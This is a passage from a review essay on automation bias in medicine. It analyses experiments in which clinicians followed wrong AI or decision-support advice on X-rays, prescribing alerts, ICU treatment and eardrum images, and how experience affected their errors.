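The bottom two rows are published figures. The accuracy with wrong advice follows from them, because each of the remaining doctors must have got exactly one of the two cases right. The top row is that accuracy plus the published differences between right and wrong advice (40 and 38 percentage points).

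Radiologists were therefore about 13 points more likely to be right when the advice was wrong. But they were also about 15 points more accurate when the advice was right, so their advantage could come entirely from being better at reading chest X-rays. This can't be checked because nobody read the X-rays without advice.

Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct answer, even if the doctor then proposed another wrong diagnosis. This probably raised the less specialised physicians' scores more than the radiologists'. If so, the radiologists' real advantage under wrong advice was larger than 13 points.

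Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from AI, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses. Radiologists also rated wrong advice a full point lower than correct advice, yet still accepted it about half the time. The other physicians rated wrong advice 0.4 points lower.

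The doctors followed wrong advice about as readily when they thought it came from a colleague as when they thought it came from an AI. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a willingness to accept advice from any source that seems competent. The mammogram readers in the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues did treat the two sources differently, but mainly by rejecting more of the AI's false alarms.

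The radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall. However, neither experience nor any other characteristic the researchers measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. This is weak evidence that experience makes no difference, because each doctor saw only two cases with wrong advice, which gives a crude measure of susceptibility. The sample was also young, with about two-thirds of the radiologists aged 25 to 34.

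The experiment can't separate commission errors from omission errors, because accepting a wrong diagnosis can involve both. Some cases involved places where doctors often overlook disease, such as behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Doctors did much better on these cases when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

### Wrong results in both directions

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) measured commission and omission errors separately, as well as how the same radiologists performed without AI. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the same X-rays four times, at least a month apart.

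The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" on each image, and an experimenter read the result aloud. The researchers had made up these results, which wrongly cleared four patients with cancer and wrongly flagged eight without it. They excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed the purpose of the experiment. The table shows the other five radiologists' error rates on the 12 cases with wrong results.

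| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI said "Normal" | False alarms when the AI said "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around the suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

False-negative advice increased missed cancers, which are omission errors, by 18 to 30 percentage points. The low miss rate without AI shows that the radiologists could see nearly all of these cancers. False-positive advice increased false alarms, which are commission errors, by 29 to 35 points. All the increases were statistically significant except the one in false alarms with the box (p = 0.052).

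Wrong advice removed a larger share of the radiologists' correct answers on the healthy patients, although the two increases look similar. Without AI, the radiologists already recommended a CT for about half of these patients, so they had far fewer correct answers to begin with. When the researchers kept the result in the record and showed no box, wrong advice reduced the radiologists' correct answers by about 31% on the cancers and 71% on the healthy patients. In the later mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, by contrast, experienced readers missed more cancers with AI but raised no more false alarms. The chest radiologists may have been easier to sway toward a CT because they were already inclined to order one.

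For the wrong advice, the researchers chose cases that radiologists were likely to get right. They argue that this made the effect smaller than it would be in practice, since people should be harder to mislead about obvious cases. Choosing these cases also left more room for errors to increase, at least for the cancers.

The box seemed to help radiologists find cancers that the AI had missed, although it appeared only when the AI rated an X-ray "Abnormal" and so never marked those cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the box saved effort on the flagged cases and left more attention for the rest. But the session with the box always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could also explain the improvement. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that the form of an explanation matters for language models too,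 with lists of possible diagnoses increasing the risk of following wrong suggestions.

The six radiologists had between 1 and 14 years of experience, but six people are too few to tell whether the senior ones were better at resisting wrong results.

### When the AI's answer stays on file

In two of the sessions with AI, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in the other they said it would not. The order of the two sessions without a box varied between radiologists, so comparing those two is fairer than comparing either with the session that had the box.

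Keeping the result raised the false alarm rate from 80.5% to 86.0% (p = 0.03). The rate of missed cancers also rose, from 26.7% to 33.0%, but not significantly (p = 0.13). Across the five radiologists, these differences amount to about two answers out of 40 and about one out of 20, so the evidence for the effect is weak, although the effect is plausible.

Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI if the disagreement is recorded. If a patient sues, a lawyer could show that the software flagged a cancer and the radiologist dismissed it. No radiologist in the experiment faced that risk, so the pressure to agree with the AI could be stronger in a hospital.

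Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the worry is reasonable. In one, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people considered hypothetical lawsuits over missed abnormalities. They tended to see radiologists as more culpable for missing something that AI had found. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for an error if the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Telling jurors the AI's error rates also reduced perceived liability.

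A radiologist who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to follow the AI both when it flags an abnormality and when it does not. Two readers in the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues also mentioned this reason, and greater skill would not remove it.

### Years of practice and the overall benefit of AI

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) is the largest chest X-ray analysis of differences between individual readers. It covered 140 radiologists, 324 patient cases and 15 findings, including fluid around the lungs and broken ribs. The radiologists either read some cases with AI and others without, or read the same cases both ways.

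For each finding, the radiologist gave a probability between 0 and 100, and the AI's output was also a probability. The researchers measured the benefit of AI as follows:

*error = distance between the radiologist's probability and the reference probability*

*benefit = error without AI − error with AI*

For example, if the reference probability was 80 and a radiologist said 60 without AI and 70 with it, the error fell from 20 to 10, a benefit of 10.

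Averaged over all findings, the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from a harm of about 1.3 points to a benefit of about 1.4. For comparison, their average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Yu and colleagues then tested whether years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit. They had this information for 136 radiologists.

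None of the three was a reliable predictor, and combining them did not help. The radiologists who the combined model predicted would benefit more gained 0.07 points on average, while those it predicted would benefit less gained 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated the half of the radiologists who gained 0.47 points from the half who lost 0.36. But the estimates for the model's two groups were each uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect of experience.

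Measured skill did not reliably predict the benefit of AI either. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the benefit on another. When they used the same cases for both, regression to the mean made the weakest readers appear to gain the most. This adds to doubts about the mammography result in which the six most accurate readers seemed to lose the most from computer-aided detection.

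These findings don't show that experienced and inexperienced radiologists are equally prone to automation bias, because the measure of benefit combines help from good AI predictions with harm from bad ones. A senior radiologist who ignores the AI would have a benefit of zero, as would a junior one who always follows it, if the gains from its good predictions equal the losses from its bad ones. To compare the two groups' automation bias, the researchers would have had to break down the effect of the AI's errors by experience.

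They did examine how the AI's errors affected all the radiologists together. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error grew by 16.8 points. The AI was that far off in only 371 judgments, compared with more than 176,000 in which it was within 20 points.

Predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. Radiologists even improved, on average, when the AI's probability was moderately too low, possibly because it corrected those who had set their own probability too high. The largest underestimates, which come closest to a missed disease, were harmful on average, but the estimated effect was too imprecise to be statistically significant. These results do not establish that false-positive advice is the main danger, because a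 low probability for an ambiguous finding is different from a "Normal" label on a clear cancer.

In a related experiment by some of the same researchers, 227 radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions for chest X-rays, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026). This is the opposite of automation bias, but the two can coexist. A radiologist may generally underuse the AI and still make a serious error when it is badly wrong.

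### Correct alerts for emergency physicians

Many chest-imaging experiments measure only whether AI helps. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, for instance, 24 physicians found 85.6% of abnormalities with AI and 75.7% without it. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to the 2021 experiment with radiologists and other physicians, used only correct advice. Such results help in deciding whether to use AI, but they can't show which physicians would make errors by following incorrect advice.

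*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) surveyed 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can quickly become life-threatening. Each doctor judged 20 chest X-rays alone, then saw the output of commercial AI software, which was correct on every image, and said whether they would order a CT scan.

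The table covers the five subtle cases, in which the pneumothorax was hard to see.

| | General practitioners | Emergency residents | Emergency specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 119 | 59 | 53 |
| Recognised the pneumothorax without AI | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| Recognised it without AI, or ordered a CT after seeing the AI's output | 80% | 89% | 92% |

Correct AI alerts seemed to help experienced doctors as much as junior ones. Specialists began with the highest accuracy, but all three groups gained about 30 percentage points. The bottom row exaggerates the AI's contribution, because 138 of the 349 extra cases caught across the three groups came from doctors who had said, before seeing the AI's output, that they were unsure and would order a CT. Excluding those cases reduces the gain from 30 points to about 18.

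The measure also could not have detected harm. A doctor who recognised the pneumothorax at first counted as having caught it even if they later changed their mind, so the score could only stay the same or rise.

The difference is larger across all 20 X-rays when the doctors are grouped by years in practice. The share of cases in which recent graduates wanted a CT rose by 25 percentage points after they saw the AI's output, compared with 13 to 14 points for the more experienced groups. This fits the idea that beginners respond more to AI. However, 30% of all answer pairs were contradictory, partly because the questionnaire had no option for doctors whom the AI had persuaded to order a scan. Excluding these pairs cut the overall increase from 18.6 points to 5.1.

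Cırıl and colleagues argue that experience is not a sufficient safeguard because specialists changed their decisions a lot in the subtle cases. But those specialists were responding to correct alerts, as good doctors should. The researchers also suggest that automation bias might explain some of the contradictory answers, meaning that doctors abandoned a correct judgment after a wrong AI output. This could not have happened, because the AI gave no wrong outputs in their experiment.

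*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which incorrect AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' accuracy by 4.3%. The radiographers also trusted the AI less.

The wider medical literature also has few tests with wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Only 13 of the 45 analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. Two reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

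### Radiologists' agreement with AI in routine practice

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied real clinical work instead of running an experiment. They analysed 117,063 chest CT scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A US hospital system introduced AI for these scans at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none.

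Years since medical school made no significant difference. Radiologists with more than 20 years of experience agreed with the smallest share of the AI's positive results (81%), and those with six to ten years agreed with the largest (87%). The most experienced radiologists may be slightly more sceptical, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

As with the airport screeners, agreement rates are a poor measure of automation bias. The researchers had no independent diagnosis for most patients, and senior and junior radiologists could have the same agreement rate even if the seniors rejected more of the false alarms and the juniors rejected more of the real clots.

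Agreement with the AI changed much more with time since the hospitals introduced it. Radiologists rejected about 30% of its positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists who used chest X-ray AI said they learned its typical errors and checked those findings more carefully. Rejections may have fallen because radiologists became familiar with the AI's strengths or because they became complacent. Changes in the software's interface or in which radiologists read the scans may also have contributed.

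If the AI's accuracy and the mix of patients stayed the same, radiologists in the second year diagnosed a clot in about 18 more of every 100 patients the AI flagged. Either they had been missing real clots in the first year, or they were accepting false alarms in the second. Independent experts could tell which by reviewing a sample of the flagged scans from both years.

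## Prescribing alerts and hospital treatment advice

The chest CT records could not show whether radiologists had begun to accept false alarms or to find clots they used to miss. Prescribing experiments avoid this problem because the researchers write the cases. They know which medicine is dangerous for each patient, and they can make the software fail to warn about it or warn about a safe one instead.

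### Correct, missing and false alerts

Lyell and colleagues used this method to measure omission and commission errors in the same 120 medical students. Faulty alerts increased commission errors about twice as much as omission errors.

The students were in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. Each prescribed for nine invented patients in a simulated prescribing system. For each patient, they read a short history and entered a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal for one patient, serious for five and significant for three.

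In three scenarios, an alert appeared when the student entered the dangerous medicine. In another three, the software gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. Students did the remaining three knowing the alerts were switched off. To get past an alert, they had to remove the medicine or give a reason for keeping it.

The students could catch the software's mistakes by checking a standard drug reference, which they could open from the alert or the ordering screen. The researchers told them to believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert. They also told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always double-check. The software was actually wrong in half of the scenarios in which it was running.

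| | Short list | Short list, with interruption | Long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe drug, alerts off | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| Prescribed the unsafe drug, correct alert | 7.5% | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| Prescribed the unsafe drug, alert missing | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Withheld the safe drug, alerts off | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Withheld the safe drug, correct alerts only | 4.2% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
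| Withheld the safe drug, false alert | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |

The interruption came while a student was reading the drug reference. To continue, the student had to find and remember three pieces of information and calculate a dose. The interruption had no significant effect on either kind of error. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the half-finished orders on the screen helped students pick up where they had left off, which might be harder on a busy ward. They also had to leave out scenarios in which the interruption never happened, 36 with the alerts off but only four with faulty alerts, so the conditions are not perfectly comparable.

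Short lists had three medicines and three other facts about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result, while long lists had eight medicines and nine other facts. When the alerts were faulty, list length did not significantly affect omission or commission errors. However, students without alerts missed about as many unsafe drugs on short lists as on long ones, so the long lists may not have been hard enough to test the effect of complexity. The only clear difference was that students without alerts withheld the safe drug more often on long lists.

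Every faulty scenario combined a missing alert with a false one. A student who had noticed that each list contained one dangerous medicine might have assumed the false alert had identified it and stopped looking. Some omission errors could therefore have resulted from the false alert as well as the missing one.

### When students looked up the drug

The prescribing system recorded which drug reference entries the students opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used these records to study verification in the scenarios without interruptions.

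| | Looked up the drug | Error rate after looking it up | Error rate without looking it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drug, alerts off | 47% | 35% | 57% |
| Unsafe drug, alert missing | 15% | 46% | 83% |
| Safe drug, false alert | 49% | 46% | 83% |

Students looked up a drug about half the time when an alert warned them about it, but rarely when the alert was missing. With a false alarm, people at least know what to check. Similarly, in the training experiment with students in a flight simulator, teaching them about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

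Students made 91% of their omission errors without opening the entry for the unsafe drug, but only 65% of their commission errors without opening the entry for the drug they withheld. In the remaining third or so of commission errors, they opened an entry that contradicted the alert and still withheld the drug. An entry that doesn't list a danger may be less convincing than an alert that warns of one. Some students may also have opened the entry without taking in what it said, as operators in the process-control experiments did.

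Fewer lookups do not fully explain the omission errors. With the alerts off, students who didn't look up the unsafe drug made 73 errors in 127 scenarios. With the alerts on but the needed one missing, they didn't look it up in 203 scenarios, 76 more than before. Even if all 76 had ended in an error, the total would have been 149, but it was 168. The missing alert probably also discouraged students from using what they already knew.

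Students at the same stage of training differed a lot in how much they checked. Thirty-four opened at least one reference entry in every scenario, while 11 never opened any. The more careful students may also have known more about medicines, which could partly explain the lower error rates among those who looked up a drug. Still, the researchers varied the alerts, and this clearly changed how much the students checked. They spent 34% of their time reading the reference with the alerts off, 27% with faulty alerts and 18% with correct ones.

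### What a student sample leaves open

The students' average age was 24. More than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing. The scenarios copied the work of junior hospital doctors, so the results probably apply to people starting that job, but they include no comparison between levels of experience.

Experienced prescribers would presumably spot more of the unsafe drugs without help. They would then make fewer omission errors in total, but would have more correct decisions that a missing alert could turn into errors. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera add that a doctor may know which illnesses rule out a medicine without knowing all the drugs it interacts with. Any protection from experience might therefore vary with the kind of danger.

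Experience with alerts could also matter. Clinicians often override alerts, and a doctor who has dismissed hundreds of them may be hard to mislead with a false one but may also dismiss a correct one. Even the students overrode 8.3% of the correct alerts, often because the medicine treated the patient's condition or the patient already took it. False alerts raised the students' error rate more than missing alerts did, but this difference could be smaller, or reversed, among doctors who are tired of alerts.

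### General practitioners and wrong prescriptions

Goddard's experiment included doctors with a much wider range of experience. The 26 general practitioners had practised for 2 to 40 years, with an average of 16. Goddard published the work with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt in 2014.

Each doctor read 20 short cases with a diagnosis already supplied, typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it. A simulated support system then recommended a treatment, and the doctor could change the prescription. The recommendation was wrong in six cases. For a pregnant woman with Lyme disease, for instance, the wrong advice was doxycycline, which is unsuitable in pregnancy, instead of amoxicillin. For a man with asthma and a painful inflammatory disease of the spine, the wrong advice was an anti-inflammatory drug that can make asthma worse.

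Nearly all the errors the system could cause were commission errors, because it always recommended something. The exceptions were cases where the advice was incomplete. For example, the wrong advice for an infected elbow was to give a painkiller, without the antibiotic the patient needed.

When the advice was wrong, the doctors abandoned roughly 34% of their correct answers (the 27 negative consultations described earlier). By the same rough calculation, they corrected about 38% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, so wrong advice misled them at almost the same rate as right advice helped them. Goddard also concluded, using a different test, that they did no better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

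Goddard's marking makes these figures less certain. Doctors sometimes named the right drug without a dose. She marked that first answer as correct if they then adopted a wrong dose from the system, and as wrong if they adopted the right dose. This probably increased the number of apparent switches in both directions.

### Experience, confidence and trust among the doctors

Doctors with more years of practice changed their answers much less often after seeing the advice (a correlation of −0.61). Greater skill is unlikely to be the reason, because their first answers were not significantly more accurate. They were not more confident in those answers either. They may have had settled prescribing habits, though the experiment did not test this.

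It is less clear that experience protected them from wrong advice. The 14 doctors with up to 12 years of practice made more negative consultations than the 12 with at least 15 years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Goddard gives a p-value of 0.07, which appears to count only differences in the expected direction. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.14. With only 27 negative consultations among 26 doctors, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and Goddard acknowledges in the abstract that the low number made the analysis difficult.

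Doctors who change fewer answers can also miss chances to correct their mistakes. Those who switched more often made more negative consultations, in which a right answer is changed to a wrong one, but most switches between right and wrong answers were improvements. The correlation between years of practice and accuracy was slightly positive before the advice (0.23) and slightly negative after it (−0.19). Less experienced doctors may therefore have gained more from the system overall, though neither correlation is statistically significant.

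Doctors had been less confident in the answers they later changed than in those they kept, with average ratings of 3.76 and 4.5 on a six-point scale. Taking advice when unsure makes sense, but it helps only if the advice is good. Harder cases lowered the doctors' confidence and accuracy but did not lead to significantly more negative consultations.

Doctors' general trust in decision support did not predict whether they would switch answers. Those who said they trusted this particular system had changed more answers, but had not made significantly more negative consultations. Goddard asked about the system at the end, so doctors may have reported trusting it because they had already taken its advice. Even the four doctors who called the advice unreliable had each changed between two and four answers, and two of them had made negative consultations.

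Doctors who used decision support more often at work made about as many switches as those who hardly used it, with no significant difference in negative consultations. Goddard asked the doctors how often they used such systems, but not whether they had seen one fail.

The small sample weakens all of these comparisons. Goddard had estimated that she needed 72 doctors. A mailing company emailed about 3,000 for her, but only 23 clicked through to the study. She had to drop a planned comparison of doctors working with and without time pressure.

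### Doses and antidepressants

*Automation bias* in prescribing can be subtler than choosing a plainly wrong drug. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, AI recommendations significantly shifted the doses that doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation made no substantial difference. The researchers found no correlation between clinical experience and the doctors' AI-supported decisions. But a shift towards the AI's dose can be an improvement, so this result concerns reliance on advice in general rather than automation bias specifically.

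*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* came closer to measuring errors because its simulation included unsafe AI recommendations. Physicians prescribed fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, then saw what the AI suggested. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). The researchers found no significant correlation between how far physicians' first doses were from the group's average and how often they accepted unsafe advice. An unusual dose is at best a rough sign of low skill, since doses varied widely even when the physicians had identical information.

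In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians choosing antidepressants had an average accuracy score of 0.357 with no recommendation, 0.299 with a wrong one and 0.384 with a right one. Only the drop with wrong recommendations was statistically significant compared with the unaided score. The drop of about 0.06 is modest, but it is roughly a sixth of the unaided score, which was already low.

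### Three decisions for each breathless patient

Selective prediction, in which an AI withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and notifies the user, might prevent these errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 US clinicians who treat hospital patients. The results below come from their 2026 revision.

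The patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. Jabbour and colleagues focused on three common causes with different standard treatments: pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways, treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three or none, so each case required three separate decisions.

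Each clinician saw nine cases based on real patients, with a history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They treated the first three without AI. For the next six, an AI scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. Three of these six cases included at least one condition that the AI usually got wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see only some of them. In the second group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the scores for conditions that the AI usually got wrong, while the patient's other scores stayed visible. Before continuing, clinicians in this group had to confirm that a deferral meant the patient might or might not have the condition, and that they should judge for themselves.

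The main analysis covers the 28 patient conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, out of 135.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions that clinicians left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions significantly increased both kinds of error. Unnecessary treatments, which correspond to commission errors, rose by 15 percentage points, and missed treatments, which correspond to omission errors, rose by 10.

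Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatments but none of the increase in missed ones. The increase in false negatives mentioned in the paper's full title is relative to working without AI. Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions missed just as many treatments. Undertreatment may still be the worse problem in these patients, because delaying antibiotics for a severe infection can be dangerous.

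### How strong is the evidence for undertreatment?

The clinicians always worked without AI first, so a growing reluctance to treat as the survey went on could have contributed to the rise in missed treatments, which was nearly the same in both AI groups. Missed treatments did not rise for the conditions that the AI got right (15% without AI, and 11% to 13% with it), but the correct scores that clinicians saw for those conditions could have offset any growing reluctance.

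The results for diagnosis are also less worrying than those for treatment. Jabbour and colleagues preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome. It fell from 63% to 53% when clinicians saw wrong predictions and recovered to 62% when the AI withheld them. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with withheld predictions, though the rise was not statistically significant, and false diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%. When the AI withheld a prediction, clinicians seem to have leaned towards deciding that a condition was absent, which would explain both changes.

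Selective prediction also looks better across all conditions combined. Weighting the published accuracies by the number of conditions gives about 73% correct treatment decisions without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the selected predictions withheld. These figures are rough. They probably overstate the method's benefit because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and a hospital would not know those diagnoses in advance.

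### Why a deferral can lead to undertreatment

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may interpret a deferral as a weak "no", even after confirming that it is not one. People used to software that flags what it finds could easily make this mistake. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may attract too much attention. If the AI gives heart failure a high score and defers on pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily and seems to explain why the patient is breathless. The clinician may then prescribe a diuretic and no antibiotic, although the patient needs both.

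Forgetting is unlikely to be the cause. Clinicians had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions for every patient before choosing treatments, so they must have considered the condition that the AI left out, at least briefly. A reminder to consider it might therefore add little.

The experiment did not test these explanations against each other. A future experiment could do so by having the AI withhold all three predictions for some patients. If clinicians still undertreated those patients, the visible predictions could not be responsible. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues, in which the AI showed either everything or nothing and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. That result fits the idea that partial information causes the undertreatment, but identifying animals is very different from treating patients.

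Undertreatment after a deferral differs from a classic omission error because the deferral shows the clinician which decision the AI has left open and gives no false reassurance. When a prescribing system gives no alert, the clinician can't tell whether the medicine is safe or the software has missed a danger. The clinician can still miss the illness after a deferral, but making the AI's visible predictions more accurate would not necessarily help, and could even make matters worse if clinicians became more inclined to accept those predictions as a complete explanation.

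### Professional training and previous use of decision support

Jabbour and colleagues also compared physicians with physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose medical training is shorter. Separately, they compared clinicians who had used decision support at work with those who had not. They did not test these differences for statistical significance because the groups were too small.

| | Physicians | Physician assistants and nurse practitioners | Had used decision support | Had not used it |
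|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 191 | 66 | 78 | 181 |
| Correct decisions, no AI | 62% | 66% | 61% | 64% |
| Correct decisions, wrong predictions shown | 52% | 48% | 52% | 52% |
| Correct decisions, predictions withheld | 54% | 61% | 61% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, no AI | 32% | 31% | 35% | 30% |
| Missed treatments, wrong predictions shown | 40% | 43% | 38% | 43% |
| Missed treatments, predictions withheld | 43% | 41% | 37% | 43% |

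Wrong AI predictions lowered the accuracy of physician assistants and nurse practitioners by 18 points, compared with 10 for physicians. Without AI, they had been slightly more accurate than physicians, so lower skill doesn't explain the larger drop. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that physician assistants and nurse practitioners may be less confident in their own judgment or more used to accepting other people's diagnoses, since they typically work under a physician's supervision.

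Longer training did not seem to prevent undertreatment after a deferral. Missed treatments were 11 points above the baseline among physicians and 10 points above it among the others.

Previous use of decision support made a larger difference. When the AI withheld predictions, the rate of missed treatments among clinicians new to such tools was 13 percentage points above their rate without AI, compared with 2 points for those who had used them before. Part of this difference arises because the experienced users missed more treatments without AI. When predictions were withheld, the rate was 43% for new users and 37% for experienced users, a gap of 6 points.

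When clinicians saw the wrong predictions, missed treatments rose by 3 points among experienced users of decision support and by 13 points among those new to it. Unnecessary treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups (14 and 13 points). Familiarity with such tools may therefore have reduced omission errors but not commission errors. That would be consistent with Goddard's experiment, which tested mainly commission errors and found no effect of how often doctors used decision support.

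Experience with the tools may not be the reason. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that previous users understand AI's weaknesses better, but these clinicians were also older and more often men and physicians. Being a physician alone can't explain the result, because physicians as a group undertreated after deferrals as much as other clinicians. The survey also asked only whether people had ever used a "clinical decision support tool" in practice. Such a tool need not involve AI, and just four of the 78 who said yes used one for at least half of their patients.

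## Students, trainees and specialists: ear infections, autism, ECGs and pathology

In a Swedish experiment, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) grouped participants by career stage, whereas Jabbour and colleagues had grouped clinicians by profession and by whether they had ever used decision support. The Swedish team gave medical students and three groups of primary care doctors the same pictures of eardrums, first without advice and then with it.

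### Ear infections and an invented AI

The 259 participants looked at 21 pictures of eardrums on a large screen, for 30 seconds each. Seven were normal, seven had fluid behind them without an acute infection, and seven were acutely infected. Doctors who mistake fluid for an acute infection may prescribe antibiotics that the child doesn't need.

Participants chose a diagnosis for each picture and rated their confidence. Immediately afterwards, they went through the same pictures in a new order, with percentages that supposedly came from an AI but had been made up by one of the researchers. The percentages favoured the right diagnosis for 18 pictures and a wrong one for three.

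Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. On the three pictures where the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, while average confidence stayed at 3.2 on a six-point scale. These pictures were already harder than the rest, which made the AI's mistakes difficult to spot.

Because everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, Hedman and colleagues could follow individual decisions. They sorted these by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right, using a method from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). The ratios below use four of the eight possible patterns.

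| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Number of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 174 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 148 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 746 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 784 |

The first row contains the negative consultations. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, give the formula that turns the first two rows into a measure of automation bias:

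*automation-bias ratio = [lost ÷ (N − lost)] ÷ [kept ÷ (N − kept)]*

"Lost" is the number of right answers that participants abandoned after wrong advice, "kept" is the number they held on to, and *N* is the total number of decisions, 5,439. The result is (174 ÷ 5,265) ÷ (148 ÷ 5,291), or about 1.2. Because *N* is so large, dividing 174 by 148 gives almost the same answer.

A second ratio measures harmful rejection of advice. It uses the same formula, but replaces "lost" with the wrong answers that stayed wrong despite right advice (746) and "kept" with the wrong answers that participants corrected (784). The result is 0.94. Clinicians can do much worse. In one study of MRI reading that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the ratio was 6.94, so clinicians given right advice kept their wrong first answers far more often than they corrected them.

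### What a ratio below 1 means

| | Students | Up to 5 years | 6 to 10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 78 | 74 | 34 |
| Automation-bias ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Right answers lost after wrong advice (approximate) | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| Harmful-rejection ratio | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Correct on wrong-advice pictures, without AI | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
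| Correct on wrong-advice pictures, with AI | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Excess error rate | 18 points | 16 points | 15 points | 20 points |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the most experienced doctors abandoned nearly half of their right answers. Their automation-bias ratio, which is the number of right answers abandoned divided by the number kept, was 0.9. Hedman and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people, so they write that these doctors were not misled.

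The trend across the groups is also weaker than the ratios make it look. The share of right answers lost after wrong advice falls from about 58% among students (about 45 of 77) to 47% among the most experienced doctors (about 27 of 57). The counts are small because each person saw only three pictures with wrong advice, so the 34 most experienced doctors made just 102 such decisions. Hedman and colleagues did not test whether the ratios differed between groups and gave no confidence intervals. If every answer were independent, a difference this large between the students and the most experienced doctors would arise by chance about one time in five.

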